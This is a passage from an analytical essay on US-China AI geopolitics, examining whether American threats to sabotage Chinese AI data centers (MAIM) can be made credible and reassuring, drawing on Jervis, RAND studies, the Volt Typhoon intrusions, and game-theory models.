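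The first figure is Delaney's estimate of a belief held in Beijing, but he drew his reasons mainly from the original paper, its critics at three American organizations, and the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. He argued that China is a competent state with good spies, so its beliefs about superintelligence should be closely related to the truth. His reasons for doubt were that more of the influential people in China seem skeptical that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence, and that predicting a new technology's effects is harder than spying on its development.

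The Cairo Review essay offers a different guess, that officials in Beijing certainly knew of the American idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. If that lowered Delaney's first figure to 40%, his total would fall to about 14%, compared with 32% if the figure were 90%. Published Chinese sources don't provide enough evidence to choose confidently between the two figures.

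Delaney expected China to distrust American promises to respect its sovereignty, so he did not make the mistake that Hypothesis 12 describes. His numbers are about Chinese sabotage of American projects. He noted that the same logic would apply with the countries reversed, but he did not estimate how likely Beijing would be to see American sabotage as defensive. It seems no one else has either.

### How Washington reads Chinese access to American networks

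Americans have already faced something like a sabotage threat. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transportation and water networks. The agencies judged that the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told Congress that they meant to "wreak havoc and cause real-world harm to American citizens and communities."

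China denied responsibility for the intrusions. But in April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked them to American support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning. If they were right, Beijing was keeping the ability to commit sabotage in reserve to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so its officials may well have considered this defensive.

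Most people in Washington did not see China's intrusions into American infrastructure as defensive, and they had good reasons. Disrupting water supplies would hurt civilians, and China had hidden the intrusions and then denied them. MAIM's advocates want to attack data centers instead, and to discuss the rules beforehand. These differences are real, but American officials inferred hostile intent from hidden access to their infrastructure, and China's private explanation did not change their minds. They should expect Chinese officials to be at least as suspicious of American hackers inside Chinese data centers.

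The dispute over distillation followed the same pattern with lower stakes. ABC News reported that in September 2026 the same three agencies called Chinese companies' efforts to extract capabilities from American models "aggressive, malicious." The Chinese commerce ministry replied that many AI companies use the technique and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

### Whether Beijing thinks its own aims are plain

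Hypothesis 12 should apply to Chinese officials as much as to Americans. The closest thing to an example in the Tsinghua collection is Xiao's statement that China "has repeatedly demonstrated" its openness to international dialogue on AI safety. She cited policy documents and Chinese scientists' participation in international discussions, and regretted that people often overlook this.

Xiao does not quite fit the hypothesis, because she realized Americans were not convinced. But she seems to have thought the evidence was enough and Americans were failing to look at it. She asked Washington to change its mindset and suggested no comparable change for Beijing. An American skeptic would answer that a government with hostile aims could have published the same documents.

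The skeptic could also point to Chinese ambitions that Xiao left out. Xi wants China to have a world-class military by mid-century, with AI as an important part of it. Kendra Schaefer, commenting on Xi's speech for DigiChina, saw China's support for freely available AI models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di similarly urged China to use cheap, open models to gain commercial and geopolitical influence. Chinese officials may sincerely regard these models as a gift to poorer countries, but Americans have reason to see them as a bid for influence.

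Qi came closer than Xiao to seeing both countries from the outside. He noted that senior American military leaders had tried to signal restraint and that China had repeatedly denied wanting an arms race. He thought neither effort had made much difference because neither country was willing to look weak.

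## Whether reassurance can make a sabotage threat readable

A government that knows it overestimates how clearly rivals can see its intentions could try Jervis's remedy, which is to create an office that reconstructs the rival's view and to include a section on that view in every policy paper. Jervis did not expect this to be easy, and he found it hard to name even a mild international conflict in which both sides fully understood each other's views.

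The office would have to learn what the rival values as well as what it thinks of the sender. In the 1960s American officials worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible. According to Jervis, they missed the main problem, which was that the North cared enough about reunification to fight the long war the Americans were threatening. He also repeats a story about a British general, Jack Dill, who punished an unenthusiastic officer by barring him from the remaining exercises. The punishment gave the officer what he wanted, because he had been counting the days until he could leave for a grouse-shooting party in Scotland.

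Analysts may also stop once they reach a comfortable answer. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, argued that the United States should threaten what Soviet leaders valued, including the forces that kept them in power. Jervis agreed with the principle but noticed that it assumed Soviet leaders knew they depended on those forces. If they believed their own speeches, they would expect the Communist Party to be popular enough to recover after a war. An American office could make a similar mistake if it found that Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI and concluded that they would excuse an American threat meant to prevent that loss of control.

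Chinese participants might catch errors that an American staff would miss. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Americans reviewing their team's plan among themselves could easily have approved it.

### A policy paper that includes the rival's view

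Suppose the American defense secretary plans to announce that the United States can now disable any foreign data center that runs an intelligence recursion without outside supervision. In the draft speech, the secretary promises to use this ability only in self-defense and denies seeking commercial advantage. Jervis's office might write the following notes on the draft.

| What Washington means | What Beijing can observe | A hostile reading that fits | What would tell the readings apart |
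|---|---|---|---|
| It can stop one dangerous kind of project | An official boast about disabling data centers | American hackers are already inside Chinese networks and can cripple any industry | Almost nothing about the tools, which would be the same in both cases |
| Ordinary AI work is safe from attack | A technical term with no agreed threshold | Washington will stretch the term to cover any Chinese model that catches up | A published threshold, and a record of leaving alone projects just below it |
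| A supervised project has nothing to fear | No inspection agency exists | Inspectors will steal trade secrets and choose targets | Inspectors from neutral countries, with equal access to American sites |
| Fear is the motive | Chip controls, speeches about winning, and no limit on American projects | The rule exists to keep China behind | American projects that stop at the same threshold |

A speechwriter could fix very little of this, because most of the remedies in the last column are actions rather than wording. The office's most useful advice might be to postpone the speech until engineers have agreed on a threshold and the president has decided whether American companies will observe it.

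The office should also record how likely it thinks each reading is, because otherwise officials would probably remember having expected whatever happened. If it gave the hostile reading in the bottom row a 20% chance, and intelligence later showed that most Chinese officials held that reading, the office could start its next forecast from a better estimate.

Chinese coverage of the proposal Stokes made in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a rough check on these invented notes. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language news article whose headline calls the idea extremely reckless, presented it as using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The article acknowledged that a think tank does not make government policy, but held that open discussion of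 strikes poisons the atmosphere anyway. That allowance would not extend to a speech by a defense secretary, who speaks for the government.

Stokes also suggested that the Defense Department and the NSA start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. An American planner could regard this as a safeguard against hitting the wrong target, but a Chinese official could just as easily see it as a search for a pretext.

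### Why sabotage is harder to explain than a missile

An army can parade a missile without making it less useful, but cyber sabotage often depends on a flaw that the target has not found and that its engineers will repair once they know about it. A state that proves it can carry out such sabotage will therefore often lose the ability to do so. It could instead demonstrate an old tool that it no longer needs, or disable a test facility of its own in front of foreign observers. Either demonstration would show some skill, but not that the state's current tools were only for stopping a recursion.

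Access is a further problem because hackers would probably have to enter the rival's networks well beforehand, and stay there, to stop a recursion at short notice. The same access would let them copy the rival's models or shut down its data centers during a war over Taiwan. A Chinese engineer who found their software might work out everything it could do, but he could not tell from it under what circumstances Washington meant to use it. He would also remove it, and the Americans would have to break in again to keep their threat credible.

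Quiet does less to build trust when attacks can be hidden. Schelling argued that each day without a shot confirms the assurance, but this is true only if both sides can tell whether anyone has fired. Soldiers on a border can tell, but engineers whose training run has failed may never learn whether it was sabotaged. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, pointed out in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish, which weakens deterrence by retaliation. The same uncertainty weakens assurance, because an innocent government cannot prove that it did nothing.

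Preparing for open strikes with missiles or aircraft would avoid some of these difficulties, since the weapons still work after a state reveals them and everyone would notice an attack. But such preparations would alarm the rival far more, and they would fit a plan for general war as well as a plan to stop one project.

### Stated conditions and the trouble with checking them

The least demanding form of reassurance is to state exactly which projects would provoke sabotage. The sender gives up some freedom of action, and the rival learns how far it can safely go. An expansionist state would accept that limit without much hesitation, because it could later reinterpret the condition or break it. Stating the condition is still useful, since a rival cannot comply with a rule it does not know. The condition would be better evidence of motive if the sender kept to it for years, especially while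 a Chinese company just below the threshold was taking business from American ones.

Asking to inspect a rival's projects is a poor way to reassure it, because an expansionist state would also gladly inspect its competitor's data centers. The offer carries a risk for the state making it only if that state opens its own sites, which could expose trade secrets and show a possible attacker where to aim. An expansionist state with a secret bid for dominance would refuse such access if it thought the inspectors could find the project.

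In AI Frontiers in August 2025, Arnold argued that computing power, chips and data centers, which are the easiest things for states to watch, are unreliable measures of progress toward superintelligence because better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much. His example was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost much less to develop than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by it.

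Arnold identified three other obstacles. Progress may come in bursts, too fast for monitors to recognize a breakthrough and respond. Development is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites. And the spying that monitoring requires is hard to distinguish from stealing secrets to win the race, so each side may respond to monitoring as it would to theft.

A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to understate its progress, as Arnold noted. If China truthfully said that a project had stayed within the limit, American officials who expected a lie would therefore be unable to tell the difference.

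Arnold described two mistakes that could follow. If American spies missed a new kind of model, China might reach superintelligence unopposed. If they saw China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and thought it was pursuing superintelligence, Washington might sabotage a harmless project and start a cycle of retaliation. Fear of missing a real bid for superintelligence would push officials to act on weak evidence.

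The second mistake can undo a sincere assurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States monitors 20 compliant Chinese data centers and has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 88%. Even if the United States attacked after only a quarter of its alarms, China would have about a 40% chance of being attacked despite complying fully. That is roughly the level at which the threat in the earlier numerical example stopped working. Chinese officials could believe the American promise and still doubt that compliance would keep them safe, because they doubted the accuracy of American intelligence.

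Arnold thought MAIM could work if states tracked a wider range of measures and agreed on clear thresholds for action. Other scholars doubt that better monitoring is possible without exposing too much. According to the editors' introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by intruding deeply into a state's economic and military secrets.

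Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or giving it verifiable watermarks. This might calm fears about AI in weapons. It would do less to clarify a threat to sabotage recursive AI development, because a company could automate its research on ordinary civilian hardware, and that research could produce the system everyone fears.

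### Limits on the sender and exposure to attack

A government that threatened to sabotage any recursion abroad could also forbid recursion at home. This would counter the hostile reading in the bottom row of the policy paper more directly than any speech. But the United States would give up what may be the fastest route to better AI, disappoint its own companies, and risk that China or a third country was cheating.

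Accepting an effective limit of this kind would work as a costly signal because an expansionist state that wanted a monopoly would refuse it. But a state that wanted only to stay ahead might gladly accept it, since a freeze could preserve its lead. Chinese officials would want to know whether the threshold allowed them to catch up. A rule that let both countries advance to the same level would be more persuasive than one that stopped both where they stood, and Washington would give up more by accepting it.

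Mueller's chapter also considers rewards, such as sharing technology, that make leaving a rival alone more attractive than attacking it. Similarly, if China could share in the medical or industrial benefits of American AI, it would lose less by complying with a sabotage threat and giving up a forbidden project. A state determined to dominate would be reluctant to share anything that strengthened its rival, though it might offer products that it could later withdraw.

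Under reciprocal vulnerability, the sender leaves its own projects open to sabotage, as MAIM's advocates want when they discourage hardening. The risk is considerable, because a data center exposed to Chinese sabotage is probably exposed to terrorists and other governments too. An expansionist state would not want to accept this exposure, since its rivals could then stop its bid for dominance. But the exposure is hard to demonstrate, because Beijing would have to believe that it could reach the most important American sites and that no protected copy existed elsewhere.

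Nuclear weapons may already supply some of this reassurance. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argued that AGI would not provide either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, a China that gave up a forbidden AI project would still be too dangerous to invade. But Chinese leaders would have to believe this, and much of the argument for MAIM is meant to persuade governments that superintelligence might defeat nuclear forces.

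### Two plans based on resilience

Some strategists would rather drop the sabotage threat than explain it. Mazarr proposed that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington would make this its public doctrine, disclose more about its posture and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. The two governments could also work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

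Mazarr acknowledged that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He gave more weight to resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities, building backups, and preparing society for accidents and attacks involving AI. He also wanted the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind.

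Mazarr's disagreement with MAIM is partly about what kept the peace during the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed the idea that each side should leave something valuable exposed. Mazarr stressed that each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. In his view, MAIM reverses this by making the first strike a permanent part of the system.

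The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, also relies on resilience. They add capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces, whereas Mazarr adds promises of restraint. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to preserve as many options as possible for later leaders. They do not aim to win the race or slow it down.

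Mazarr's plan offers Beijing more reassurance than Frelinger and Mueller's, but it depends more on a forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers one country complete dominance. He also thinks Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual. But if recursive self-improvement moved quickly, a promise not to interfere would be hardest to keep just when it mattered most. Mazarr partly concedes this when he says that a single profound threshold could change both sides' calculations.

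Neither plan would reveal much about American motives. Under Mazarr's, a Chinese analyst would see protected American data centers, heavy spying on Chinese AI, continued investment and a promise of restraint. An American government that wanted dominance would willingly do the first three and could also make the promise. Under Rideout, the analyst might not be able to tell weapons for countering Chinese AI from weapons for attacking with American AI. Like the householder's bars in Jervis's comparison, the hardening would at least not threaten anyone directly, but it could also shelter a bid for superintelligence.

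Resilience has the advantage of depending less on how the rival reads the sender. A Chinese government that wrongly expected an American attack would be less likely to strike first if a strike would accomplish little. It might also feel less pressure to rush if its own data centers could survive an attack. But resilience would require Washington to give up much of its ability to stop a dangerous Chinese project, which the advocates of MAIM consider too great a sacrifice.

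### When a believed reassurance still fails

RAND's research on preventive attack helps show what reassurance can and cannot change. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to go to war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but found a preventive attack more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

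*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the later version of the study on the factors that matter: the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, the expense and losses they would involve, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Diplomats can hope to influence the last of these, but a promise of peaceful intent does not change how much power AGI would give its owner. Hardening against attack affects the second and third factors, so the study recommends dispersed and redundant data centers.

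The finding about monopolies creates a problem for any American assurance. Suppose China stops its project because it trusts Washington, and the United States then builds AGI first. Washington would have a monopoly to protect and more reason to sabotage any Chinese attempt to catch up. Chinese leaders could believe that today's American officials were sincere and still expect Washington to break its promise once relying on it had weakened China. Limiting the American project would address this fear, but stating more clearly when Washington would use sabotage would not.

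Explaining the threat could also make matters worse. To show that sabotage is self-defense, American officials have to explain how completely a superintelligence might let its owner dominate others. Yet *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as the later version is called, concludes that the odds of preventive attack are highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger grows if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. An explanation that convinced Beijing would therefore give it a reason to attack American data centers. Clark saw a similar dilemma in telling policymakers about powerful AI at all.

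An exercise at RAND gives this worry modest support. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) put participants through an imagined AI crisis. Those who expected an advantage from moving first favored a more aggressive American response. Although the participants knew they were playing a game, the result fits the study's claim that beliefs about the technology can push leaders toward force.

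Whether belief in the other side's restraint helps depends on what each side wants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modeled the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produced the most economic growth, but each country did better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival did. In that game, an American promise not to sabotage China would not protect the United States even if Beijing fully believed it. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes made the competition worse.

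Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue instead that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. Root's final model comes closer to this view. Cooperation could become possible when he added the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't act as its makers intended. A separate RAND model suggests that incentives will favor acceleration until the countries have common knowledge of such risks and can use it to coordinate. Washington may therefore gain more from convincing Beijing that an uncontrolled system would endanger both countries than from convincing it that Americans mean well.

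Even a perfect assurance may fail if the target has enough to lose by stopping. In the earlier example, the target expected a 60% chance of an attack if it went ahead, and an attack would mean a loss of 100. Even if it were certain of safety after complying, it would go ahead whenever the project was worth more than 60 to it. A Chinese government could value its project at far more than 60 if it expected an American monopoly to leave it almost powerless, as Delaney judged likely in his review for IAPS, and thought the project might prevent this. It could then keep building even if it accepted that the American threat was defensive and trusted that the sabotage would end when the project did.
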